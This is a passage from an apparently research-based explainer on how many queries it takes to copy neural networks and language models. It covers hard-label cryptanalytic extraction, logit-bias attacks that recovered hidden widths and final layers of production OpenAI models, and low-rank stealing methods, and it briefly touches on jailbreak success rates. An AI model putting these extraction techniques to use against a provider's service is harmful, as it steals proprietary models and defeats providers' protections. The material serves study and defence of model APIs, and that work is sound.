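The difference could produce an inverse relation even if the attacker learns nothing from one attempt to the next. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. An attacker then needs about 4.6/p attempts for a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. If each signal is paired with the label of the same attempt, and the reply determines the label, the true leak is the label's entropy. As p rises from 0.1% to 10%, the number of attempts falls from about 4,600 to 44, and the leak rises from 0.011 to 0.469 bits. On log-log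 axes, a line through those two points has a slope of −1.25.

In the jailbreaking task, a classifier assigns the label from the reply. Under the same pairing, adding logits or reasoning could not increase the true amount of information leaked about the label, because the reply alone determines it. A higher estimate would have to come from a higher success rate or from the estimator extracting information more easily from the longer signal.

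This probably doesn't account for the whole result. The measured adaptive slopes are much closer to −1 than to −1.25, and the same link should have produced a steep line for the non-adaptive attacks but didn't. A cleaner experiment would fix the property in advance, for example which of two known models is answering, and add a known amount of noise. The researchers could then calculate the leak exactly instead of estimating it from attack outcomes.

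### Estimating a leak from samples

Kaneko and Baldwin couldn't calculate the leak, so they estimated it with three methods, MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE. Each trains a network, called the critic, to tell real pairs of signal and label from mismatched ones. The estimate rises as the critic gets better at this. A critic that misses a pattern produces an underestimate, so in principle each method gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Kaneko and Baldwin used the largest of the three estimates and called it conservative, and the MBZUAI article also calls it conservative.

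For a defender, the dangerous error is underestimating the leak, because the formula divides by it. Suppose the true leak is 0.1 bits per query and the critic estimates only 0.02. The formula then gives 333 queries instead of 67, and a provider who allows 200 would wrongly conclude that the model was safe. This error is in addition to the formula's own. A valid query bound needs an upper limit on the leak, such as the one from Scarlett and Cevher's method. *SPORE* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reuses the formula for a different attack, with a reference upper limit of 1.5 bits per query based on its own observations.

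The estimates may not be reliable lower bounds. The guarantee applies to averages over the true distribution, but a critic uses a finite sample. Choosing the highest of three noisy estimates also tends to push the result up. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, also found an error in the proof that MINE converges with a reasonable number of samples.

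There is a proven limit on every method that estimates a lower bound on entropy from samples without assumptions about the distribution. If a method's lower bounds are correct 99% of the time, then with N samples it will almost always report at most 2 ln N + 5 nats. This is because a sample can easily miss rare events. If no value occurs twice in the sample, a distribution with enormous entropy can look exactly like one with a limited number of possible values, so a cautious method has to allow for the smaller entropy.

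The limit hardly matters for a yes-or-no label, which can reveal at most 1 bit, but it matters a great deal for extraction, where a long reply could reveal hundreds of bits about the hidden model. Certifying a leak of 100 bits this way would take around 10^14 samples. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating two entropies separately and subtracting one from the other. They show that this can give realistic estimates for large amounts of information, but the result isn't guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound.

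The leak is much easier to measure when the tester chooses the possible secrets in advance. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) uses a finite list of m equally likely secrets and tracks the exact probability of each as the answers arrive. The information revealed is log₂ m minus the average entropy that remains. With 1,024 candidates and an average of 7 bits of uncertainty left at the end, the answers have leaked 3 bits. Averaging over a finite number of sessions leaves some sampling error, but the method doesn't rely on a critic that could miss a pattern. A provider could do the same with a list of candidate models, but it would have to compute how likely each one was to give every answer. The result would apply only to the queries in the test, and a copier who asked better questions could learn more.

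## Why real extractions cost far more than the bound

The best-documented query counts for copying neural networks come from cryptographers, who treat a network's weights like the secret key of a cipher. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, copied small image classifiers from hard labels alone. Each classifier took a 784-pixel greyscale image as input, had four or six hidden layers of 16 ReLUs, and output one of ten classes. The researchers trained two on handwritten digits and two on pictures of clothing.

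A digit classifier with four hidden layers has 13,546 parameters, or 433,472 bits at 32 bits each. Each query returns one of ten labels, which carries at most log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, so the bound is about 130,000 queries (2^17). The attack used 5.3 billion queries (2^32.31), about 41,000 times the bound. Two more hidden layers add 544 parameters and raise the bound by 4%, but the attack then used 106 billion queries (2^36.62), about 20 times as many.

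The 130,000 figure is not a proven minimum either, because it uses 32 bits per parameter, which is a storage size. Ito and colleagues recovered each hidden neuron's weights to within about one part in 100,000, or roughly 17 bits of precision. Using 17 bits per parameter lowers the bound to 69,000 queries, a change of about a factor of two, which is small compared with the 41,000-fold gap.

### Where the queries went

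A ReLU network divides its input space into regions. Within each region, every ReLU stays on or stays off, so the network is a linear function. The boundary between two labels is therefore flat inside each region and usually bends where it crosses into the next, because a ReLU switches there. A copier who sees only labels can follow the boundary until it bends. The copier collects many such bends, groups them by ReLU, and solves for each ReLU's weights, one layer at a time. Ito and colleagues introduce a step that determines which side of a bend the ReLU is on, without further queries.

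Nearly all the queries were used to collect bends. For the four-layer digit classifier, all the later steps together took fewer than a million. The researchers chose to collect 20,000 bends for each network with four hidden layers and 400,000 for each with six. Each bend took about 265,000 queries in both cases, so the total rose 20-fold only because they collected 20 times as many bends. They found that 20,000 might be too few for six layers, but 400,000 is not a measured minimum.

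A single bend takes many queries because the copier measures the direction of the boundary on each side of it, one pixel at a time. That requires 784 binary searches per side, each with dozens of queries. Most of these measurements are redundant because the direction is always a combination of the first layer's 16 weight vectors. A copier who already knew that layer could find the direction from 16 measurements instead of 784. Ito and colleagues collected their bends before recovering any layer. Recovering the first layer early could, in principle, reduce the queries needed for later bends by a factor of almost 50. Many of the answers the attack received revealed far less than 3.32 bits, because a copier could have predicted them from earlier ones.

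The 5.3 billion figure is thus the number of queries one method used, and Ito and colleagues list more efficient collection as a problem for future work. Their copies contained every neuron except those that were active for at most 1% of random inputs. Each copy chose the same class as the original on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 test inputs. Those inputs were random noise, so agreement on real images of digits or clothes could differ.

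### Attacks that see the full numerical output

A copier who receives the network's raw output to 64-bit precision can detect where a ReLU switches anywhere in the input space, not just on a label boundary, because the slope of the output changes there. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, used these changes to recover a network with one hidden layer and 100,480 parameters from 2^21.5 (about 3 million) queries. At 32 bits per parameter and 64 bits per answer, the bound is about 50,000 queries, so the attack used 59 times as many.

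Attacks on networks with one hidden layer have limited room for improvement. Jagielski and colleagues calculated that the number of queries their attack needs grows in proportion to the number of weights, and argued that no attack can improve on this by more than a constant factor. They use the same algebraic argument that applies to logistic regression, which assumes that a copier can't recover several weights from the digits of one answer.

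Deeper networks have left far more room to reduce the number of queries. An earlier attack used 2^22 queries on a network with two hidden layers and only 210 parameters. Using a different method on the same network, Carlini and colleagues needed only 2^16 queries, a 64th as many, and recovered the weights more precisely.

In *Navigating the Deep*, presented at Eurocrypt 2026, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) attacked networks with eight hidden layers. One had eight ReLUs per layer and 6,793 parameters. Finding its weights up to their signs took 2^27.44 queries, and finding the signs took another 2^26.77, or 296 million in all. The copy contained 99.7% of the weights that could affect the output, but on a quarter of inputs at least one of the missing weights was active.

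| Network | Answer | Parameters | Bound at 32 bits per parameter | Queries used | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 16 (Jagielski and colleagues) | Ten 64-bit numbers | 12,500 | 625 | 150,000 | 240 |
| One hidden layer of 128 (Carlini and colleagues) | One 64-bit number | 100,480 | 50,000 | 3 million | 59 |
| Hidden layers of 40 and 20 (Carlini and colleagues) | One 64-bit number | 4,020 | 2,000 | 370,000 | 180 |
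| Eight hidden layers of 8 (Liu and colleagues) | One 64-bit number | 6,793 | 3,400 | 296 million | 87,000 |
| Four hidden layers of 16 (Ito and colleagues) | One of ten labels | 13,546 | 130,000 | 5.3 billion | 41,000 |
| Six hidden layers of 16 (Ito and colleagues) | One of ten labels | 14,090 | 136,000 | 106 billion | 780,000 |

Depth seems to widen the gap more than returning labels instead of numbers does, although the rows differ in method as well as in network. A comparison within one attack also suggests that depth matters. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a label-based attack on a network with 64 inputs and 64 ReLUs in each hidden layer. The first two layers have the same number of parameters and so the same bound, but extracting the first took 2^24.30 queries and the second 2^30.76, or 88 times as many.

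They also recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a classic image classifier, from 2^30.96 labels. An earlier attack that used raw outputs needed 2^27.29 queries, about a thirteenth as many. A 64-bit number holds 19 times as many bits as a label chosen from ten, so raw outputs reduced the number of queries by less than this crude comparison of sizes would suggest.

All the attacks in the table assume that the copier knows the architecture and may send any real numbers as input. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, removed the need to know the architecture for copiers who see raw outputs. Their copier guesses the width of a layer and tries to recover the next one. If the guess is five too large, for example, the recovered weight vectors end in exactly five zeros. Knowing the architecture saves the copier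 few bits, because four layer widths of up to 1,024 take 40 bits to specify, compared with 433,472 for the weights of the four-layer classifier.

### Whether label-only extraction is polynomial

An attack is polynomial if the resources it needs grow no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Exponential requirements might double with every added neuron, and they soon become infeasible. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first label-only attack that could in theory recover the whole function of a ReLU network. By the paper's formula, the number of queries is proportional to 2^n for n neurons. For 64 hidden neurons, as in the four-layer classifiers, that factor alone is 1.8 × 10^19.

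Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, introduced the idea of following the label boundary to its bends, and argued that the number of queries and the computing time are both polynomial. They reported extracting a trained image classifier with 935,370 parameters. But in that experiment their program read gradients and the states of individual ReLUs directly from the network, which a copier can't do. They later ran the whole attack from labels alone on a smaller network, whose weights were constructed to be orthogonal rather than trained. Ito and colleagues point out that orthogonal weights make the signs much easier to recover.

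A year before their end-to-end attack, Ito, Miura and Todo challenged the polynomial claim in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). To find a bend that belongs to a given ReLU, the copier needs some inputs that turn that ReLU on and others that turn it off. Ito et al. trained 20-layer networks, fed them random inputs, and looked for the ReLU in each layer that switched least often. The probability of that ReLU's rarer state fell exponentially with depth.

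They also found that the number of bends discovered for a ReLU is proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a random input turns it on. For a ReLU that is on half the time, 2p(1 − p) is 0.5. For one that is on 99% of the time, it is 0.0198, so its bends turn up about 25 times less often. If only one input in a billion turns the ReLU off, its bends turn up about 250 million times less often than if it were on half the time.

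A copier can ignore a ReLU that is always off, but one that is always on contributes to every answer, and if the copier doesn't know its weights, the error spreads to later layers. Ito and colleagues infer its effect from bends produced by the next layer. The resulting copy is correct as long as that ReLU stays on.

Both sides can be right because they make different assumptions. The 2024 attack is polynomial if every ReLU switches reasonably often, and its inventors warned that it would miss any neuron that doesn't help shape the boundary. The 2025 experiments show that some ReLUs in deep trained networks switch too rarely. But they tested only one way of searching, so they don't prove that every method needs exponentially many queries. The high query count is also for exact functional equivalence. A copier who wants agreement on nearly all random inputs has little reason to care about a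 ReLU that switches on one in a billion of them.

### Regions that a copier has to find

Finding a rarely switching ReLU is a mild case of a search problem that can be made arbitrarily hard. Jagielski and colleagues proved this using networks that output zero outside a tiny patch of the input space. Three ReLUs can turn one pixel's brightness into a bump, a function that is zero outside a narrow interval. Another ReLU adds up the bumps for k pixels and gives a positive output only if all k brightnesses lie in the right intervals. With 256 brightness levels there are 256^k possible patches and, as with the password, a query that misses rules out only one of them, even if the service returns its output to full precision.

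With 16 eight-bit pixels, the 48 ReLUs that form the bumps are enough to hide the patch in any of 2^128 places. Identifying its location takes 128 bits, so at 64 bits per answer the bound is two queries, while the worst case is 2^128. Adding another pixel requires three more ReLUs and adds 8 bits to the bound's numerator, but it multiplies the worst-case number of queries by 256.

Trained networks contain less extreme versions of this. To learn a weight that connects a ReLU in one layer to a ReLU in the next, the copier needs points where the later ReLU switches while the earlier one is on. Liu and colleagues call the weight query-intensive if such points are rare, and unreachable if there are none but both ReLUs can be on together elsewhere.

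One test doubled the number of switching points from 3,000 to 6,000 per layer, assuming that the copier had already recovered the earlier layers perfectly. In a network with 16 ReLUs per layer, the number of missing query-intensive weights fell from 25 to 7. In a narrower network it fell from 11 to 5, but the eight unreachable weights still could not be recovered. Ito and colleagues later recovered such weights by looking at the next layer's bends, so the limit came from the method rather than from the information in the answers.

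A copier who tolerates small errors doesn't need to search for a hidden patch, because a copy that always outputs zero is wrong only inside the patch. The search matters only if the copier wants exact equivalence or cares about the model's behaviour inside the patch.

### Enough information, but no way to use it

The other cause of the gap is computation. Suppose a hidden model contains a pseudorandom function, which computes each output from the input and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can feasibly tell the outputs from random bits. The copier knows the function's design but not its 128-bit key. Each one-bit answer rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys, so after 148 answers, the chance that any wrong key still fits is about one in a million. With 64-bit answers, three are enough.

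Those few answers determine the model's output on every possible input. For a copier with unlimited computing power, the bound of 128 one-bit answers is therefore almost exact. A real copier still has to find the key. Trying keys one by one at a billion billion per second would take about 5 trillion years on average, and nobody knows a much faster way for a well-designed function.

More queries don't help. The copier can store the answers it has received, but on a new input it can only guess, and a one-bit guess is right half the time. It can't make even a rough copy, though it could easily make one of the network with the hidden patch. This is true even though the copier can choose the inputs, which it couldn't do with the pseudorandom generator discussed earlier.

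Limited computation is also part of the reason Ito and colleagues' attack needs so many queries, although recovering the four-layer digit network took only about two minutes once they had the bends. A copier with enough computation could test all 2^433,472 settings of the network's 32-bit weights and keep only those that fit every label it had collected for random inputs. A setting that disagrees with the hidden model on at least 1% of inputs would fit the labels of n random inputs with probability at most 0.99^n. After 30 million labels, this probability is so small that almost certainly no such setting would remain.

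Thirty million random labels contain enough information for a copy with 99% agreement, slightly more than the extracted copy of this network achieved on random noise (98.5%). The attack used about 180 times as many queries. Nobody can search all 2^433,472 possible settings, so the attack uses the extra queries to take clean geometric measurements that make the remaining computation easy.

Better algorithms can reduce the computing time. In the 2024 attack, the copier has to work out which bends belong to the same ReLU. Chen and colleagues reported in 2026 that doing this for 2,000 bends would take 847 hours with the original test. Their own test took about a minute and needed no extra answers.

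### Which hardness results allow chosen queries

Many proofs that some small neural networks are hard to learn assume a learner who can't choose its inputs. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) proves results for three kinds of access. In each, the learner tries to predict the network's output on inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution.

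| What the learner receives | Chosen inputs? | Hidden layers in the hard networks | Unproven assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate averages over random inputs and their outputs | No | Two | None |
| Random inputs with exact outputs | No | Two | Learning with rounding is hard |
| Exact outputs for any inputs | Yes | Six | The decisional Diffie–Hellman problem is hard |

The first row is the statistical-query model, in which a query asks for an average over the whole distribution, such as how often the output is positive, and the reply may be slightly off. By the theorem, the learner needs more than polynomially many of these averages unless they are extremely precise. The theorem covers noisy gradient descent and most other methods proven to learn neural networks, so it is relevant to a student trained on random inputs. It does not limit a copier who looks at individual answers.

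One of the proofs shows how much harder it can be to learn from averages than from individual examples. It uses parity functions, which indicate whether an odd number of bits in a secret subset are 1. Averages reveal almost nothing about the subset, but each example gives a linear equation, so a learner with enough examples can find the subset by Gaussian elimination. Chen and colleagues therefore call the resulting bound "somewhat unconvincing" and give a second proof based on learning with rounding.

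In learning with rounding, a secret list of numbers is multiplied term by term with a random list, and the learner sees only a rounded remainder of the total. Cryptographers believe that recovering the secret from such examples is infeasible, and this belief supports the second row of the table. A copier that can choose the inputs has a much easier task, because it can set every entry but one to zero, try different values for that entry, and work out the secret numbers one at a time.

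Only the third row applies to extraction. It uses small ReLU networks that compute pseudorandom functions, adapted to accept real numbers as well as bits. If the Diffie–Hellman assumption holds, no efficient learner can predict these networks' outputs to within a small constant error, even if it can query any point and receive the exact output. Assuming instead that learning with errors is hard gives the same result for some fixed number of layers. An efficient algorithm from 2021 can learn any ReLU network with one hidden layer from chosen queries. The paper left open whether networks with two to five hidden layers can be learned efficiently.

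These theorems prove that some networks are hard to extract, but not that any particular trained network is. Ito and colleagues copied a digit classifier from labels, even though it also had six hidden layers. Other models have structure that a copier can exploit. For example, efficient query algorithms exist for language models whose output probabilities form a low-rank table. A provider also wouldn't gain much by building a pseudorandom function into its model. The outputs that depend on the key would be safe, but they would look random to customers too, and a copier could leave them out and copy the rest.

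## Truncated outputs

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens computes 100,000 probabilities for every token it writes, or 1.6 million bits at 16 bits per probability. A service that returns only the five most likely tokens and their probabilities sends at most about 163 bits per token, and one that returns only the sampled token sends at most 16.6. Some services also withhold the model's reasoning. If the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 50-token answer, returning only the answer lowers the maximum number of bits sent about a hundredfold. Researchers have tested how much withholding the reasoning hampers a student model trained on the outputs, and a copying campaign in 2026 targeted such hidden reasoning.

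Each of these truncations lowers the maximum information an answer can leak, which raises the lower bound on queries. Truncation can't increase what a single answer leaks, because a copier with the full output could truncate it too. It protects the model less if the copier can work out the withheld values from the ones it receives.

### Three levels of detail

Zhao and Zhu (2024), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, analyzed how such cuts affect a student's error when the values are unrelated. Their teacher is a table with one row for each of S possible inputs, and each row holds a probability for each of A labels. The student gets n examples, each pairing a random input with a label the teacher draws from that input's row. They measure error by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the student's probabilities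 and the teacher's, averaged over the inputs. The copier who predicted 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for the mail sorter, when the true probabilities were 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, has an error of 0.1.

| What the student receives with each input | Best achievable error | Examples for an error of 0.1, with S = 1,000 and A = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A sampled label | √(SA/n) | 5 billion |
| A sampled label and its probability | SA/n | 500 million |
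| The probabilities of all labels | S/n | 10,000 |

The middle column gives the lowest error a student can guarantee against every teacher, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The last column sets all constants to one, so it shows relative sizes, not exact requirements. For instance, if inputs are equally common and the teacher gives every label the same probability, a student that counts labels needs about 800 million examples to reach an error of 0.1.

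With sampled labels alone, the student has to estimate every probability from a frequency, whose error shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of samples. If each sampled label comes with its probability, the student learns that probability exactly the first time the label appears with a given input, so errors come only from input-label pairs that have not yet appeared. A pair with probability p is still missing after n examples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it contributes p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected error, which is at most about 0.37/n. There are SA pairs, so the total is at most about 0.37SA/n. With soft labels, the same argument applies to whole inputs instead of pairs, which replaces SA with S.

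The number of examples falls from 5 billion to 10,000, a factor of 500,000. A full row of 16-bit probabilities takes up 800,000 bits, only about 51,000 times the 15.6 bits that a label chosen from 50,000 can carry. The drop is larger than this ratio because a sampled label usually reveals far less than 15.6 bits about the teacher. In the hardest cases, the labels come in pairs, and the student has to find out which label in each pair has probability (1 + γ)/A and which has (1 − γ)/A, for some small γ. A sample then reveals at most about 0.72γ² bits, or 0.0072 bits if γ is 0.1, and nearly all of its surprisal comes from the teacher's own randomness. The student has SA/2 such choices to learn, so dividing the bits needed by the bits revealed per sample gives a number of examples proportional to SA/γ². This is the square-root rate in the table, derived from the query bound.

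Zhao and Zhu's theorem applies to random examples, and a copier that chooses its queries can sometimes do better. With soft labels, it can copy the model perfectly in 1,000 queries, one for each input. With hard labels, choosing the inputs helps much less, because every row still needs its own large sample.

The gap between the levels also shrinks when the teacher is confident. Zhao and Zhu give a finer limit for hard labels that depends on how close each row is to certainty. If the teacher's top label always has a probability of at least 99.9%, about 10 million hard labels are enough in the example above, again with constants set to one. If every row is certain, a hard label already contains the whole row, so withholding the probabilities hides no information.

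### Why the obvious training loss fails

An early version of OpenAI's commercial GPT-3 service provided the middle level in the table, returning the log-probability of every token in the generated text. The most natural way to train a student on such data gives the wrong answer even with unlimited data.

With hard labels, training normally minimises −log q(a) for each sampled label a, where q(a) is the student's probability for it. With soft labels, it minimises the sum of −p(a) log q(a) over all labels, where p(a) is the teacher's probability. Combining the two by weighting each sampled label's loss by p(a) counts the teacher's probability twice, because the label is already sampled with probability p(a). Zhao and Zhu prove that the student then converges to the squares of the teacher's probabilities, rescaled to sum to one.

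For the mail sorter, the method turns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 into 0.667, 0.167 and 0.167. The error is 0.167, and more data does not reduce it. The method gives the right answer only if the teacher's probabilities in each row are all equal or one of them is 1.

Zhao and Zhu fix this by minimising the squared difference between log q(a) and log p(a) for the sampled labels. The student then reproduces every probability it has seen, and its error falls at the rate SA/n. The answers are the same under both losses, so a student's failure to learn from them doesn't show that they leak little information. The same was true of the number lists that carried a hidden preference.

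### What repeated sampling costs

A customer who receives only sampled tokens can still estimate their probabilities, because a token's share of the samples approaches its probability. Estimating a probability to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples. For a token with a probability of one half, a standard error of 0.01 takes 2,500 samples and one of 0.001 takes 250,000. Each further decimal place adds 3.32 bits of precision and takes 100 times as many samples. Estimating the whole distribution over tokens takes even more. With one input, Zhao and Zhu's hard-label rate becomes √(A/n), where A is the number of labels and n is the number of samples, so 50,000 labels and an error of 0.1 require about 5 million samples for that input.

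The logits of very unlikely tokens remain impractical to learn from samples. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, give an example, illustrated here with specific numbers. One model assigns two tokens logits of 40 and 0, and another assigns them 40 and 20. The second token has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ in the first model and 2 × 10⁻⁹ in the second, so a million samples from either will almost certainly all be the first token. Dividing all the logits by 40, which is what a temperature of 40 does, changes the first token's probability to 73% in the first model and 62% in the second. The difference between the models matters to a copier who wants to calculate with the logits, though one who only wants to reproduce ordinary text can ignore it.

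Experiments with real models also show how much a sample leaves out. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues replaced one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia texts and compared a model's next-token probabilities before and after. Many tokens after the replaced word, the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities had almost vanished, but many of the bits used to store them still differed. Much of the remaining information was in the probabilities of unlikely tokens, which KL divergence gives little weight.

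They then trained a network to reconstruct a hidden prompt from the probabilities the model produced after it. On the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the network recovered 23% of prompts exactly. A similar network that saw only sampled text recovered none, though its guesses shared many words with the originals. These figures measure information about the prompt rather than the model.

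The 1/ε² query count assumes that the customer can only observe sampled outputs. Some services have offered a setting called logit bias, which raises or lowers the logits of chosen tokens before the model picks one, for example to block unwanted words. This setting also lets the customer use each query to compare a hidden logit with a number they choose. According to Morris and colleagues, the number of queries needed to recover a full set of probabilities is the vocabulary size times the bits of precision. Recovering one token's probability to 20 bits would then take about 20 queries, while sampling would need roughly a trillion. The service returns one token per query in both cases, so the size of the output alone is a poor measure of how much information it leaks.

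### Logits that follow from other logits

Zhao and Zhu's figures do not apply to language models. In their table, no row gives information about another, and the only constraint within a row is that its probabilities sum to one. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts, so even the S/n rate would make copying infeasible. Students still learn useful behaviour from a few thousand answers because the entries in a language model's table are closely related.

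One relation comes from the last layer. A language model condenses the text so far into a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. The last layer multiplies these by a fixed grid of weights to produce v logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. In a toy model with a width of 2, the four logits might be x, y, x + y and x − y. A customer who knows this pattern and sees logits of 3 and 1 for the first two tokens can work out that the others are 4 and 2, so withholding those two hides nothing. In a real model, v might be 100,000 and d about 4,000.

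Two groups exploited this relation in early 2024, when OpenAI's service returned five log-probabilities per call and let customers apply a logit bias. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) considered a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096. Their numerically stable method takes 25,000 calls to assemble all the probabilities for one prompt. Once the copier has 4,096 of these outputs, any new output is a combination of them, so the copier can obtain 4,096 of its values in about a thousand calls and calculate the rest. Collecting the first 4,096 outputs takes about 100 million calls, at an estimated price of $512, so the method saves money only for someone who wants many more than 4,096 outputs, although one customer can collect the first set and share it with everyone else.

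Counting the outputs that are not linear combinations of earlier ones also reveals the width. Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the count levelled off between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the width was 4,096, since widths are usually powers of two and corrupted outputs can only raise the count. A blog post, *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs*, gives about even odds that the width is 4,608 instead, because that number divides conveniently across the chips that probably ran the model.

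Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, went further and recovered the last layer itself from two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. The models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. The researchers also obtained the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, but OpenAI, which confirmed these widths, asked that they not be published. The recovered weights matched the originals only up to a linear mixing of the columns, because earlier layers can undo such a mixing without changing the output. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the last layer.

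They also showed that a very restricted service can leak values it never returns. Suppose it returns only the probability of the most likely token, and customers can only lower another token's logit by 1. If the top token has a probability of 0.6 and the other token 0.1, lowering the other token's logit shifts some of its probability to the rest, raising the top token's to 0.64. A customer can calculate the 0.1 from this increase. In practice, this recovered only about six bits of precision per logit, because the increase is usually tiny.

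Both OpenAI and Google changed their services after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the returned log-probabilities. Using the two features together had made the attack about ten times cheaper. Finlayson and colleagues noted that the relation between logits also reduces the queries needed for the attack that remains possible, since the copier has to find only d values per output instead of v. They knew of no method that would work if a service removed logit bias altogether, but customers would lose a useful feature. A provider could also train a model whose last layer doesn't have this bottleneck, but this is the most expensive solution.

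### A minimum that structure undercuts

Carlini and colleagues also divided the bits needed by the bits per answer, as in the query bound, to see how much an attack could improve. They considered a service that returns only the most likely token and accepts a bias on up to 300 tokens at a time. If each logit could lie anywhere in a range of 100 and the copier wants it to 18 binary places, each logit takes log₂ 100 + 18 = 24.6 bits. Each answer is one of 300 tokens, so it carries at most log₂ 300 = 8.2 bits, and the copier needs at least 3.0 queries per logit. Their best attack reached this precision with 3.7 queries per logit.

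Attacks rarely come this close to their bounds. The label-only attack on a small digit classifier used 41,000 times as many queries as its bound. But the language model's bound assumes that the logits are independent, which Carlini and colleagues call unrealistic. For a vocabulary of 100,000, it gives a minimum of 300,000 queries per output. A copier who already knows how the logits are related needs to extract only 4,096 of them. At 3.7 queries each, that takes about 15,000 queries, a twentieth of the supposed minimum, provided that rounding errors don't grow too much when the copier calculates the rest.

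The cap of 8.2 bits per answer was correct, but the numerator would be wrong because it counts 100,000 unknown values per prompt when only 4,096 are free. For n prompts, the copier has to learn nd numbers for the outputs and (v − d)d more for the relation between logits, instead of nv. With a million prompts, that is about 4.5 billion numbers instead of 100 billion. Truncation reduces the information each answer reveals directly, but a sound bound has to count everything the answers jointly imply, including values the provider never sent.

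Whole answers can also be inferred from a model's other outputs. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (October 2025), Golowich, Liu and Shetty arranged logits in large grids, with prompts as rows and responses as columns. For a wide range of modern models, they could approximate the whole grid by combining a few rows. They could also generate a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or even nonsensical prompts. A provider that refuses to answer a particular prompt may therefore still reveal part of the answer through the model's responses to other prompts.

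### Learning guarantees for low-rank models

The rank of a grid is the smallest number of rows from which one can build all the others by scaling and adding. Two theorems show that a copier can learn an entire language model with polynomially many queries if a certain grid has low rank. They differ in which grid must have low rank and in the access they assume.

| | Liu and Moitra | Golowich and colleagues |
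|---|---|---|
| What an answer contains | A sampled continuation | The logits of all possible next tokens |
| What must be small | Rank of the grid of continuation probabilities | Approximate rank of the grid of logits |
| Queries that are enough | A polynomial in the rank, vocabulary, text length and 1/error | About T¹³d⁴v⁴/ε⁴, for length T, rank d, vocabulary v and error ε |

*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) shows that copying a low-rank model remains feasible even with the most truncated kind of output, sampled text alone. In each query, the copier submits the beginning of a text and receives one random continuation, without probabilities. The rank is that of a matrix with a row for every possible beginning and a column for every possible continuation, where each entry is the probability of that continuation given that beginning. For example, hidden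 Markov models, which produce text while moving at random between a fixed number of hidden states, have a rank no higher than the number of states. Earlier work needed an extra condition on the model, which Liu and Moitra removed.

The copy keeps a short list of coefficients that describes the text so far and updates it after each token. The proof is difficult because errors in these updates can grow exponentially with the length of the text. Liu and Moitra correct the coefficients at every step by moving to the nearest valid distribution, as measured by KL divergence.

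Modern language models do not have a low rank in this sense. Given a thousand different beginnings, such as those of a bedtime story, a tax form and a computer program, hardly any continuation is plausible after more than one of them. No row is therefore a combination of the others, and the rank keeps growing with the number of beginnings. This is why Golowich and colleagues work with logits, where real models come close to having a low rank.

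The copier needs the complete logits, including those of very unlikely tokens, because the method combines logits from different prompts and samples can't supply them precisely enough. The copier also has to choose its queries, because even models with a logit rank of 2 can contain a noisy parity function, and researchers widely believe that no algorithm can learn such functions efficiently from random samples.

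Their algorithm keeps a set of beginnings from which it tries to build the others, and a set of continuations on which it checks the result. When a prediction fails on a new continuation, the algorithm adds that continuation to its set and starts again. Each added continuation provides a direction that the earlier ones didn't cover. A grid of rank d has only d independent directions, so predictions can fail only about d times for each position in the text, up to logarithmic factors.

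A polynomial number of queries can still be enormous. With texts of 100 tokens, a rank of 100, a vocabulary of 50,000 and an error of 0.1, the formula in the table gives about 6 × 10⁵⁶ queries. This is only an upper limit, so a copier may need fewer.

The theorem also requires a closer fit than has been measured in real models. Golowich and colleagues measured how well grids of different ranks approximate the logits of OLMo2-1b, an open model with a billion parameters. The average error fell roughly as d^(−0.1), where d is the rank, so halving it would take about a thousand times the rank. The theorem needs the error to fall faster than about d^(−9.5). Still, a simplified version of the algorithm produced a rank-4,000 copy of a small story-writing model, and the copy wrote short stories that were readable if slightly odd.

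### Answers richer than a label

Some services return more than a prediction. For example, a bank that refuses a loan may tell the applicant what would have changed the decision. This is called a counterfactual explanation, and it normally describes the smallest change to the input that would reverse the outcome.

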